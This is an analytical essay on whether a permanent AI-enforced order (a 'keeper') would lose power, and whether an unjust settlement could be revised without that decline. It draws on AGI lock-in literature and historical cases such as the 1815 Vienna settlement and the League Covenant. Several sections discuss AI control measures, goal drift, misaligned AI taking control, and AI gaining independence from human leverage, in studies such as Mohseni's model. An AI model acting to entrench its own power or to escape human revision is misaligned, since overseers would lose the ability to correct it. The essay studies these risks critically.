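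The institution could stop a system's goals from changing by frequently resetting it to an earlier, well-tested state. If a job required long experience, a less experienced copy could supervise the system doing it and block anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order and compare their conclusions.

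The remaining danger would come from people and AIs outside the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It would then mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space and creating a rival there.

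One option, which they think goes far beyond what would be necessary, is to have a loyal AI watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 per person per year, several times the average income worldwide. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the annual cost below $900.

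#### How confident they are

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. They are most confident about an institution that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid unfamiliar problems by giving up economic growth and technological progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20 percent as fairly well supported. Lasting a trillion years is harder because the institution would have to develop space travel before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. There might also be surprises in physics, since a trillion years is more than seventy times the present age of the universe.

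These are claims about what people could build, whereas the argument from decline says that a keeper *would not* weaken. That could be true only of a keeper whose builders had solved alignment and paid for enough safeguards. One built in a hurry might fail within a few years. But stability may not take much deliberate effort. Finnveden and colleagues think that values might settle by default once people no longer died of old age, technology had stopped changing and anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal.

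### An AI-enforced constitution

The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a more concrete design in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A dominant country, company, alliance or world government wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely, so it aligns an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI might run the government itself, or every military and police AI could follow the constitution, stop anyone from building AIs that do not, and refer disputes to the AGI.

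The dominant power would keep copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that the working systems had kept to their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were aligned with the treaty. This arrangement is the closest match to the keeper. It would not require a hegemon, but it would require much better methods of determining an AI's goals from its internal workings.

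MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that such agreements could last even if both sides came to regret them. The parties to an ordinary treaty can end it whenever they all want to, but with this kind of enforcement they might be unable to do so after signing.

### Which causes of decline would remain

The keeper in this comparison has working safeguards and starts out dominant.

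| Cause of decline | What it did to past guarantors | Would it weaken a keeper? |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cost of rule | Left less income for investment | Probably not, if computing kept getting cheaper |
| Spread of technology | Let other states catch up | Only if the keeper allowed others to build comparable AI |
| Rivals | Raised the cost of defence and sometimes won wars | Not if the keeper covered the whole world |
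| Succession | Brought in leaders with different aims | Not through death, but perhaps through upgrades |
| Rebellion | Turned subjects or soldiers against the government | Hardly, once loyal machines did all the essential work |
| Loss of legitimacy | Led allies, citizens and subjects to withdraw support | Not unless the keeper still needed their support |

Gilpin expected the cost of upholding an order to rise faster than the means to pay for it. A keeper would have no citizens demanding higher living standards, and it could copy its software cheaply. If its costs grew by 1 percent a year and the economy that paid for it grew by 3 percent, the share of income spent on enforcement would halve in about 35 years. Costs might still rise if weapons of mass destruction became easier to make in secret. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to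 pay to prevent that, even without a keeper.

Preventing the spread of technology would be harder to reconcile with the keeper's limited mandate. The keeper would have to stay ahead of everyone else in AI or forbid them to catch up. A keeper that began by stopping invasions and upholding treaties would end up deciding what communities could research. The need to keep this lead would disappear at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology.

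#### Rivals

Holden Karnofsky's essay series argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that argument. He calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. He thinks technology could largely remove ageing, generational change and natural disasters as sources of instability, but he sees no strong reason to think it would stop societies from attacking one another.

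The later *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it does not fully answer this point because it starts with an institution that is already dominant. Karnofsky himself suggests some ways competition might end. Whoever first built advanced AI might gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might prove much easier to defend than to attack.

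None of this is certain, and a keeper that covered only part of the world would still have rivals, who could unsettle it by example as well as by force. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that rejects it in one century can still choose it in the next, but once it has locked itself in, it may never get another choice.

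#### Succession and rebellion

Succession may have mattered less than expected. Caplan considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, also cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so an immortal ruler would not last long unless the other causes of decline were also removed.

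A keeper could face a succession problem of its own whenever a new version replaced an old one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a guarantee under which an AI system would help build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee. Even if each upgrade had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the mandate, the keeper would have about an even chance of losing it within 700 upgrades. Testing every new version against the original, not just its predecessor, could stop small changes from accumulating, but not if the testers missed them.

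Rebellions succeed either because a government's own supporters abandon it or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Soviet soldiers, for example, stayed in their barracks in 1989, and Portuguese officers overthrew their government in 1974. A keeper would have no soldiers for rebels to win over, and with a large enough advantage in force it would defeat rebels who fought without such help. MacAskill raises the further possibility that a regime could design the minds of future citizens to approve of it. Such a regime would not need to watch them for signs of revolt.

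### Losing legitimacy but keeping power

In Modelski's scheme, a leading state loses legitimacy before it loses power. The two losses are linked because the state depends on soldiers, taxpayers and allies, who can all withdraw their support. The people a settlement wronged usually had much less influence. The Messenian helots never accepted Spartan rule, but Sparta controlled them for centuries because its citizens and most of its allies remained willing to fight.

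A keeper might not need anyone's willingness. A model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) helps show when this would be true. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI in the basic case cares only about its own output. Humans have two kinds of leverage. They can withhold something the AI needs, such as labour or computer chips, or they can impose costs on it if the two sides fail to agree.

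Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help. Let *x* be the share of resources that would leave humans exactly as well off as they were before AI, and assume that a smaller share is enough to keep them working. An exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ < 1 − *x*. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, so *x* is 0.2 and θ must be below 0.8. An AI that keeps 90 percent of its productivity without humans loses only 10 percent, so it has no reason to give humans 20 percent of the resources in return for their help.

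Once the AI needs nothing from humans, only their ability to do damage gives them leverage. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that growing capability makes AI more independent and harder to hurt. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI's dependence on people might never end.

The model is about resources, but it implies that human disapproval can weaken a keeper only while humans supply something it needs or can do it serious harm. That is most likely in its early years, when people still run the power stations and chip factories. After that, the keeper could remain in Modelski's phase of delegitimation indefinitely. Even if everyone agreed that a border was unjust, the keeper could go on enforcing it as easily as before.

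People could also lose their influence gradually rather than through a single decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people and institutions might delegate more and more consequential decisions to AI because it seemed more reliable. Each choice could be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Humans might remain numerous and prosperous. In this analysis, the existential concern arises if people permanently lose the means of revising the arrangements that govern AI, not simply if AI takes over their work.

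### Would a keeper rot?

The economist Robin Hanson gives a different reason to doubt that a world-spanning institution would last. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that many complex systems become rigid with age. As programmers adapt software to new hardware and users, for example, parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work, until someone discards the system and writes a new one.

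Legal systems get tangled in a similar way, though a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson also cites the rise and fall of empires and a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues on how premodern states decayed with age. Industries and ecosystems can keep innovating because new firms and species replace old ones. Hanson asks whether global governance would be more like an industry or ecosystem, or more like a single ageing firm.

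Some of his evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that a keeper would decline. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, but in the research he cites, age does not seem to affect how likely they are to die. Companies discard old software because they can get something better, whereas a keeper might have forbidden anyone to build a replacement. It could then become rigid and stay in charge. For people under an unjust settlement, that would be worse than if the keeper weakened, because it would become less able to correct mistakes but no less able to enforce them.

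Rot would reopen an order to revision only if it damaged enforcement, for example by leaving security flaws that the keeper could no longer repair. This is a real possibility. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity when they consider how much control a dominant institution would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is so centralised. Reloading the original AI would give the keeper fresh software, but it would not remove the treaties, precedents and exceptions that had built up around the keeper.

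Hanson asks whether keeping global governance simple and modular would be enough, but leaves the question open. A keeper with a few rules about borders and weapons would probably fare better than a world government that regulated everything.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson concedes that better methods of government could make a world state more durable. He thinks one based on existing forms of government probably would not last long, but he worries more about one run by futarchy, his proposal to use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. Such a government, with its own survival as the goal, might be quite effective at preventing rivals from arising. If competence is what makes a world state durable, a superintelligent keeper should do at least as well.

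### Drift through learning

The objection that values change is more serious. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Cities and nations can last for centuries, yet their values often change greatly, and individuals change theirs within a lifetime. He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning did not change.

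Error correction does not solve this problem, because an AI's goals can shift while its hardware works perfectly. A keeper's job requires it to learn. Suppose its mandate forbids armed attacks across borders, and a community finds a way to ruin its neighbour's harvests without sending anyone across. The keeper must decide whether this is an armed attack, and its decision affects how it interprets the term in later cases. After thousands of such cases, it might be enforcing a rather different rule.

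Finnveden and colleagues propose having many copies of the keeper, with slightly different histories, vote on such questions. A vote can cancel out random drift, but not a change that the same new information causes in every copy. A less informed copy might notice such a change but could not easily tell whether the more experienced copy had gone wrong or learned something important.

An institution that feared drift enough could always side with the older version and keep its systems away from troubling ideas. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with these options could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift. That seems plausible, but the surest method is to stop learning, which would leave the keeper less prepared for anything unexpected.

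Selection among the keeper's own copies could also change its goals. In one part of Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, so an aligned population stays aligned only while misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss. Exact copying leaves little variation for selection to act on, but systems with different experience would still differ, and the systems that policed the others could drift too.

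AI systems are not yet reliable enough for such a mandate. Mohseni cites studies in which they acted on goals their developers did not intend. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, AI behaviour is difficult to steer reliably, and preserving the intended behaviour through many generations of systems would presumably be harder.

A keeper whose goals had drifted might still be as powerful as before. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure to solve alignment would probably leave misaligned AI in control rather than bring back ordinary human politics. Drift therefore threatens the permanence of the rules more than that of the keeper. It could end an unjust settlement, but it could just as easily replace a fair one with something worse.

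### Distance and aliens

A keeper could not supervise distant parts of space from Earth. If settlers a thousand light years away broke a rule, the keeper would not find out for a thousand years, and its response would take at least another thousand to arrive. It would need copies of itself there, and they might develop differently. In a 1998 paper, Hanson imagined space colonisation as this kind of process, with much variation and selection.

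Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry the same error-corrected goals and a procedure for resolving differences if two branches later met. This works only if the keeper has already solved the problem of drift, since help would arrive far too late for a branch that went wrong. A keeper that wanted only to outlive the Earth could avoid most of the difficulty by occupying a few neighbouring solar systems, which messages could reach in a few years.

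The distance between stars might even make a keeper unnecessary for lock-in. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be far easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever claimed them first could hold them indefinitely. An unfair initial division would then last without a keeper, so no keeper's decline could reopen it.

Alien civilisations are the one kind of rival a dominant institution could not stop from arising, and they might already be stronger when it first encountered them. In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson expects such competition in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever" is not really at issue. Finnveden and colleagues also think the first encounter is probably billions of years away. If a keeper lost power then, the claim that it would never weaken would be false. But a billion years is about forty million human generations, which is too long for anyone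 living under an unjust settlement to wait.

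## What a permanent keeper would do to an unjust settlement

If a keeper held on to both its power and its rules for as long as people lived under it, any settlement in those rules, just or unjust, would last too, unless the rules provided for revision. Past guarantors lost decent settlements as well as bad ones, so permanence isn't obviously worse than what came before. A small model helps show when it would be worse.

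### Turnover compared with permanence

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Suppose each new order has a 40 percent chance of being just. If the order is permanent, there is a 60 percent chance that the world will be unjust forever.

If each order lasts a century and ten follow one another, on average 40 percent of the thousand years are still just. But the chance that all ten orders are unjust is 0.6 to the 10th power, or about 0.6 percent, and the chance that all ten are just is about 0.01 percent. Turnover makes both extremes very unlikely without changing the average.

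The average does change if just and unjust orders last for different lengths of time. If a new order is just with probability *f*, and just orders last *J* years and unjust ones *U* years, the long-run share of just time is *fJ* / (*fJ* + (1 − *f*)*U*). If *f* is 40 percent, just orders last 200 years and unjust ones last 100, the share is 80/140, or about 57 percent. The average also rises if people get better at founding orders. In the last row of the table, the chance that an order is just starts at 40 percent and rises by three percentage points with each new order.

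| Arrangement | Average share of just time, percent | Chance of a thousand unjust years, percent |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent order | 40 | 60 |
| Ten orders of a century each | 40 | 0.6 |
| Just orders last 200 years, unjust ones 100 | 57 | 0.6 |
| Just orders last 100 years, unjust ones 200 | 25 | 8 |
| Ten orders, each better founded than the last | 53.5 | 0.04 |

Turnover therefore raises the average only if unjust orders fall sooner than just ones or if people set up later orders better than earlier ones. Otherwise it only spreads the risk over more orders, and it usually brings wars. If ten years of war separate each order from the next, the share of time spent under just orders falls from 40 to 36 percent when all orders last a century, and from 57 to 53 percent when just orders last twice as long as unjust ones. These figures include the time lost to war but not the deaths.

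It is unclear from history which row is closest to the truth. Resistance can bring unjust orders down sooner, but the evidence is mixed on whether revision favours justice.

The model also assumes that whether each order is just is independent of whether the previous one was, but new leaders often take over old settlements. The Atlantic slave trade began under Portuguese leadership, continued under the Dutch and reached its height under the British. To allow for this, suppose an unjust order has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another unjust one, and a just order has a 30 percent chance of being followed by an unjust one. The average share of time spent under just orders is still 40 percent, but the chance of ten unjust orders in a row rises from 0.6 percent to about 8 percent.

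If a just order prevails 57 percent of the time under turnover, a permanent order does better on average only if its founders have more than a 57 percent chance of making it just. They might have that chance if they deliberated for years instead of dictating terms after a war. Even then, someone could reasonably prefer turnover, because an unjust permanent order would never end.

### Moral error at the founding

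In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives reasons to doubt that any generation would get a permanent order right. Almost every past society did terrible things that most of its members thought acceptable. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a strange coincidence if the present generation were the first without such blind spots.

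A keeper can also be wrong in many ways. Williams imagines someone who is 95 percent confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen questions are independent, this person should be only about 46 percent confident (0.95 to the 15th power) that none of the practices is catastrophic. The same calculation applies to a keeper's rules. If each rule independently had a 95 percent chance of containing no catastrophic error, a framework of two rules would have a 90 percent chance of containing none, and a framework of eighteen would have about a 40 percent chance, which happens to be the figure in the model.

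Caution does not solve the problem, because many of the possible errors lie in opposite directions. Williams points out that a country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few if it has a duty to rescue people from tyrants. A keeper that stopped every invasion would settle that question permanently. It would have stopped Germany from invading Poland in 1939, but also Vietnam from invading Cambodia in 1978 and ending the mass killing by the Khmer Rouge.

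Williams assumes there are moral truths that people can get wrong. Someone who rejects this can still object to permanence, since later generations would have to live under values they did not share. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, summarises MacAskill's advice as keeping options open for those generations, who will probably have better insight.

Writing about AI raises similar worries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's, and that many people at the time would have seen no problem with them. In an example from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), developers in 2026 give too little weight to the possible sentience of digital minds. People recognise the mistake by 2050, but by then the systems are too entrenched to change. Founders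 can easily make this kind of omission because the beings who would suffer from it may not exist yet.

### No outside pressure or example

A keeper that covered the whole world would have no competitors to push it to change, as MacAskill argues about world governments and true hegemons in his essay for Forethought. He adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opponents. It may also depend on older generations dying and younger ones growing up with different ideas, as the physicist Max Planck suggested about science. If people could design their successors' values, they might lose this source of progress even without a dictator.

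The keeper considered here leaves communities to govern themselves, so they could still copy one another's schools or labour laws. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions that could prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity without permanent war. A keeper that stopped conquest might be one of those institutions. But no community could see how the world would fare under a different framework, because the keeper would enforce the same one everywhere.

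People also need a way to act on a better example. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe The Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to moral change and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. A keeper that held borders fixed would have stopped the Haitian revolution, which became a war of independence, and the secession that led to the American Civil War. It would have left persuasion and payment as the main routes to abolition.

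### Lock-in escape velocity

A keeper could become permanent without anyone choosing permanence at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. The leaders of a new world government might first entrench themselves for ten years, use that time to make it very likely that they can stay for another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty more.

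Seven such terms, each twice as long as the last, add up to 1,270 years. If the leaders have a 95 percent chance of keeping power through each term, they have about a 70 percent chance of keeping it through all seven. If every term lasted only ten years, they would need 127 terms to cover the same period, and their chance of keeping power throughout would be about 0.15 percent. With doubling, they would have about a 42 percent chance of lasting 17 terms, which add up to more than a million years.

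These figures depend entirely on the doubling, which past rulers could rarely achieve. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI might make it easier by giving regimes permanently loyal supporters. Leaders might also have respectable motives for each extension. MacAskill expects very rapid technological change to bring new dangers, such as widely available biological weapons. Mass surveillance could reduce some of these dangers while also protecting whoever controls it.

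The entrenchment could come to cover more as well as last longer. A group might at first secure only its own power, and make particular laws permanent later. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually lead to many more. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the means to make an order last indefinitely.

MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have started a process like this. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future. But the modifications matter, because the original Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and an AI that enforced the 1787 text would still require this.

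The same process could prolong reflection. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for a month, then extending the pause if its leaders need more time to think. A convention of all countries could likewise adopt a constitution for a year, then renegotiate it. Both ideas depend on the people in charge being willing to let each short period end.

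### The case for permanence

A permanent order could protect rights that people have repeatedly won and lost. France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon's government restored it in Guadeloupe in 1802, re-enslaving people who had been free for eight years. A keeper that enforced the abolition would have prevented this. Similarly, a keeper that enforced the Fifteenth Amendment would have spared Black Southerners some seventy years of disenfranchisement.

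A permanent order would also prevent wars over who makes the next one. This argument gets stronger as weapons become more destructive. If each change of order carried a 5 percent chance of destroying civilisation, humanity would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten changes. At that level of risk, a permanent order with serious faults might be the better choice, since people killed in such a war would not benefit from the revised order.

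The most ambitious argument is that a limited lock-in could prevent a worse one. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that if countries and ideologies compete freely, the ones that bring the most military power may suppress the rest, so people may need to lock in some institutions to keep other questions open. In the Forethought essay, he observes that *not* locking in one's values could seem "morally reckless" to someone who fears a later fascist takeover. He adds that a fascist could say the same about communism or liberal democracy. Anyone with power can make this argument, so it cannot show whose order should be permanent.

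Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze everyone's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition. This is a serious objection to the keeper as a barrier, because the barrier has to be stronger than anything it is meant to stop. It is less serious if someone was going to build a dominant AI anyway, since the choice would then be between keepers.

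American politicians once tried to keep the peace by protecting slavery permanently. In February 1861, with Southern states already leaving the Union, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to bar any later amendment that would let Congress abolish slavery in a state. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), it passed the House by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed. Too few states ratified it, and eleven had seceded by that summer.

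Williams accepts that the Corwin Amendment could have prevented the Civil War, but thinks peace would not have justified it. He thinks even the supporters of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. The war killed well over 600,000 people, but it led to freedom for about four million. A keeper enforcing the amendment would have saved the soldiers and kept those four million people, and their descendants, in slavery.

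The Thirteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1865, abolished slavery instead, and it would be almost as hard to repeal as the Corwin Amendment. Most people who find the Corwin Amendment abhorrent are glad that the Thirteenth is so secure, so they object more to the Corwin Amendment's content than to its entrenchment.

### A keeper installed in 1815

The statesmen who ended the Napoleonic Wars also hoped to make a lasting order. The *Treaty of Paris, May 30, 1814 (First Peace of Paris)*, published by Napoleon-Empire, committed the allies and France to "perpetual peace and friendship". A year later, the *Final Act of the Congress of Vienna/General Treaty (1815)*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, attached most of the Duchy of Warsaw "irrevocably" to Russia, made Cracow a free city "for ever" and had the king of Saxony give up districts to Prussia in perpetuity.

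European governments and rebels undid much of the Vienna settlement within a lifetime. The Belgians, whom the powers had placed under the Dutch king, broke away in 1830. Austria annexed Cracow in 1846 with Russian and Prussian consent, and Germany and Italy had become unified states by 1871. We can imagine a keeper in charge from 1815, with a mandate to enforce the settlement and the property law of its day, including slavery.

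A working keeper would have prevented Austria from taking Cracow and Prussia and France from fighting in 1870. It would also have stopped the invasions that began both world wars, which killed perhaps 70 million people or more. Any case against this keeper has to be strong enough to weigh against those deaths.

The Poles would have been among those harmed. The treaty promised them representation and national institutions, but only to the extent that their Russian, Austrian and Prussian rulers judged expedient. Under the keeper, Poland could not have regained its independence in 1918 or later. Cracow would still be a free city, but it would have to deny asylum to fugitives and deserters from the three surrounding empires, arrest them and send them back.

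Enslaved people would have suffered much more. Under the 1814 treaty, Britain and its allies agreed to return most of the colonies that France had held on 1 January 1792. Saint-Domingue was a French colony on that date, but by 1804 its formerly enslaved people had defeated a French army and founded Haiti. The European powers did not recognise the new state in 1815. A keeper that read the treaty literally might have helped France retake Haiti.

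A permanent order could also have stopped a reform halfway. In an 1815 treaty, Britain persuaded Portugal to ban its subjects from slave trading on the African coast, but only north of the equator. That November, in an additional article to the peace with France, the leading powers pledged to renew their efforts for the "complete and universal abolition" of the trade, without setting a date. The Gazette printed both agreements. Britain regarded the Portuguese treaty as a first step, but a keeper enforcing it as a final settlement would have kept the slave trade from Angola to Brazil legal forever.

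With property law fixed, Parliament could not have freed the slaves in its colonies in 1833. Governments could still have bought people's freedom from willing owners, but the keeper would have protected owners who refused to sell. The yearly chance of abolition would have fallen close to zero everywhere, even in Britain. In the United States alone, the number of enslaved people grew from about 1.5 million in 1820 to almost 4 million in 1860. By 2026, about eight generations would have been born into slavery since the keeper took charge.

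If its builders had made a superintelligent keeper care only about enforcing the law of 1815, it could have understood every argument against slavery and kept returning enslaved people to their owners.

### The same keeper with two rules

Now suppose that the keeper of 1815 enforces a ban on slavery and a right to leave, but nothing else in the Vienna settlement. There is a weak precedent for this. In February 1815 the powers at Vienna signed a declaration against the slave trade, and later treaties created mixed commissions, international courts that judged captured slave ships. According to Oxford University Press (2015), these courts freed almost 80,000 people. A keeper could have freed millions within a few years, including many in Africa and Asia whom the Atlantic treaties never covered.

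A ban on slavery and a right to leave would support each other. Russia's landlords owned roughly twenty million serfs, and the tsar's lawyers would surely have argued that serfdom was not slavery. But serfs were bound to an estate, so a right to leave would have ended the most important part of serfdom whatever the lawyers called it.

Even a mandate this short could contain a lasting mistake. The Thirteenth Amendment allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. After 1865, Southern states convicted many Black men of vague offences such as vagrancy and leased them to mines and plantations. If the keeper's ban had the same exception, the loophole would be permanent, and a right to leave would not help prisoners.

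A right to leave also depends on having somewhere to go. The 1814 treaty gave people in territories that changed rulers six years to sell their property and move to whatever country they chose, but it did not oblige any other country to take them in. About six million Black people left the American South between 1910 and 1970. Those who moved to cities such as Chicago could vote there, but most who stayed in Mississippi still could not. A right to leave does little for people who want to govern their own land, as the Poles did.

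The two-rule keeper would have left almost everything else open to change. Poland could have regained its independence and the colonies could have become states, but Europeans could also have conquered most of Africa and fought both world wars. The full Vienna keeper would have prevented those wars only by holding borders where they were. A keeper could maintain peace and still allow revision only if people could change borders without fighting.

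Such a keeper would probably not have stayed limited to two rules either. To stop secret slavery, it would have had to inspect ships, farms and households, and decide which labour contracts were really voluntary. Britain's own campaign grew similarly. In 1851 the Royal Navy attacked Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and installed a ruler who promised to end the slave trade there. Ten years later Britain annexed the town, partly on the grounds that this would end the trade completely.

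The governments that could have created a keeper in 1815 would probably have rejected the two rules. Portugal and Spain wanted to continue the slave trade, Britain and France still had slave colonies, and Russia's nobles lived off their serfs. They would have found the Vienna mandate much easier to accept, because it protected what they already had.

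## Revising a settlement without waiting for decline

A keeper that never weakened could still revise the settlements it started with if its builders gave it a procedure for doing so. Governments have been writing procedures for revising settlements since at least 1919. The argument from decline depends on the assumption that no such procedure could bring about the revisions that weakness allowed.

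### Carr on justice and force

E. H. Carr attended the Paris peace conference as a young British diplomat. By the time he published *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, in September 1939, the order made there had collapsed. In the book's chapter *Peaceful Change* (Carr 2016, a modern edition), he cites Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change cannot preserve itself. Carr thought states that defended every existing treaty would end up in a war, much as a government that blocked every reform would end up with a revolution.

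Carr doubted that courts could solve the problem, since judges apply existing law, and existing law protects the settlement in dispute. A legislature can change the law, but only if some authority enforces what it passes, and no such authority existed above states. His preferred model was bargaining between employers and workers. Workers went on strike, and employers gave way, partly because they accepted that some demands were fair and partly because they feared something worse. After many contests, both sides became willing to accept arbitration, although they knew a strike was still possible.

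A successful demand for change therefore had to rest on some shared sense of what was just and reflect what each side could do to the other. In Carr's view, giving way to a threat of force was a normal part of peaceful change. In the first edition he even described the 1938 Munich agreement, which was negotiated without Czechoslovakia, as the nearest thing to peaceful change in recent years. He removed that judgement from the 1946 edition.

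According to an essay published by E-International Relations, Gilpin agreed with Carr that the dominant state has "the moral obligation to make the greater concessions", but a dominant state is unlikely to make them without an incentive. Most of the powers that MacDonald and Parent studied did retrench, but all of them were already in decline, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a guarantor whose position was secure would do.

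Carr was one participant in a wider debate. Kristensen (2019), in *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations*, finds that interwar writers disagreed about whether to rely on politics, legal institutions or a sense of community. They also held both "negative" and "positive" conceptions of peaceful change. Roughly, a negative conception concerns only whether change happens without war, while a positive one also concerns whether the change is an improvement.

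The difference mattered a great deal to people under colonial rule. Several of the 1937 studies that Kristensen lists concern claims to colonies or transfers of colonial territory. Germany had lost its colonies in 1919 and wanted them back. Returning them might have satisfied Germany without a war, but it would have passed millions of Africans from one European ruler to another.

### When nobody can threaten the guarantor

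A keeper would remove the threat of force in Carr's account, because nobody could frighten it and it would stop communities from attacking one another. But it would also supply the enforcement that Carr thought was missing. If a court or assembly ordered a government to give up a province, the keeper could make the government comply, though it would be difficult to get anyone to issue the order.

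Some pressure would remain. In Carr's example, if the police could stop every riot, employers would still need people to work for them. Communities under a keeper could refuse to trade with or work for the beneficiaries of an unjust settlement. But refusing gives the wronged very little leverage if the beneficiaries can do without them. People whose neighbours have taken their land and driven them out, for example, have no labour to withhold from the new owners.

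People without a say would then depend on the conscience of those who have one. Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that this can be enough, but such costly efforts on behalf of foreigners have been rare. A revision procedure is useful mainly if, as decline did, it makes the powerful consider a question they would rather avoid, and if it gives the people affected more influence over the answer than they usually had.

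### Article 19 of the League Covenant

An early draft of the League of Nations Covenant by President Wilson guaranteed every member's territory, but allowed borders to change if three-quarters of the delegates thought the welfare of the peoples concerned demanded it and those peoples agreed. The final Covenant kept the guarantee in Article 10, but replaced the procedure for changing borders with a much weaker provision. Under Article 19, the League's Assembly could advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable" and to consider conditions that might endanger world peace.

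The Assembly normally needed unanimity, and lawyers disagreed about whether the parties to a disputed treaty had to vote in favour too. The state that benefited from the treaty could veto the Assembly's advice if its vote was needed, and could ignore the advice otherwise.

Bolivia tried to use the article in 1920 and 1921. It had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and had formally ceded the territory in a 1904 treaty. According to the Press Association's *League and Treaties*, the Chilean delegates replied that the article did not apply because the treaty had been carried out. They also protested against any attempt to use the League to recover ceded territory. If Chile was right, the Assembly could not discuss a settlement that the winner had fully enforced.

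A committee of three jurists then found that the Assembly could not itself change a treaty and that Bolivia's request was out of order in the form submitted. Bolivia still has no coast, and in 2018 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate Bolivia's access to the sea.

China raised Article 19 in 1929, hoping to end treaties that exempted many foreigners from its courts. The Assembly agreed that a member could put such a question on its agenda, but it never gave any advice under the article before the League dissolved in 1946. China got the revision through the kind of bargaining Carr described. Britain and the United States gave up these privileges in January 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan.

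### Three provisions of the UN Charter

Article 14 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly recommend measures for the "peaceful adjustment" of any situation, "regardless of origin", that could harm general welfare or friendly relations. The phrase about origin was a compromise with the American senator Arthur Vandenberg, who wanted the Charter to mention treaties explicitly at the San Francisco conference of 1945. No state has a veto in the Assembly, although Article 12 restricts its recommendations on disputes that the Security Council is handling. The main weakness of Article 14 is that states can ignore the Assembly's recommendations.

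In November 1947 the Assembly used much of Article 14's language when it recommended dividing Palestine into an Arab and a Jewish state. Thirty-three members voted in favour and thirteen against. Arab leaders rejected the plan, Britain would not enforce it, and a war decided the borders.

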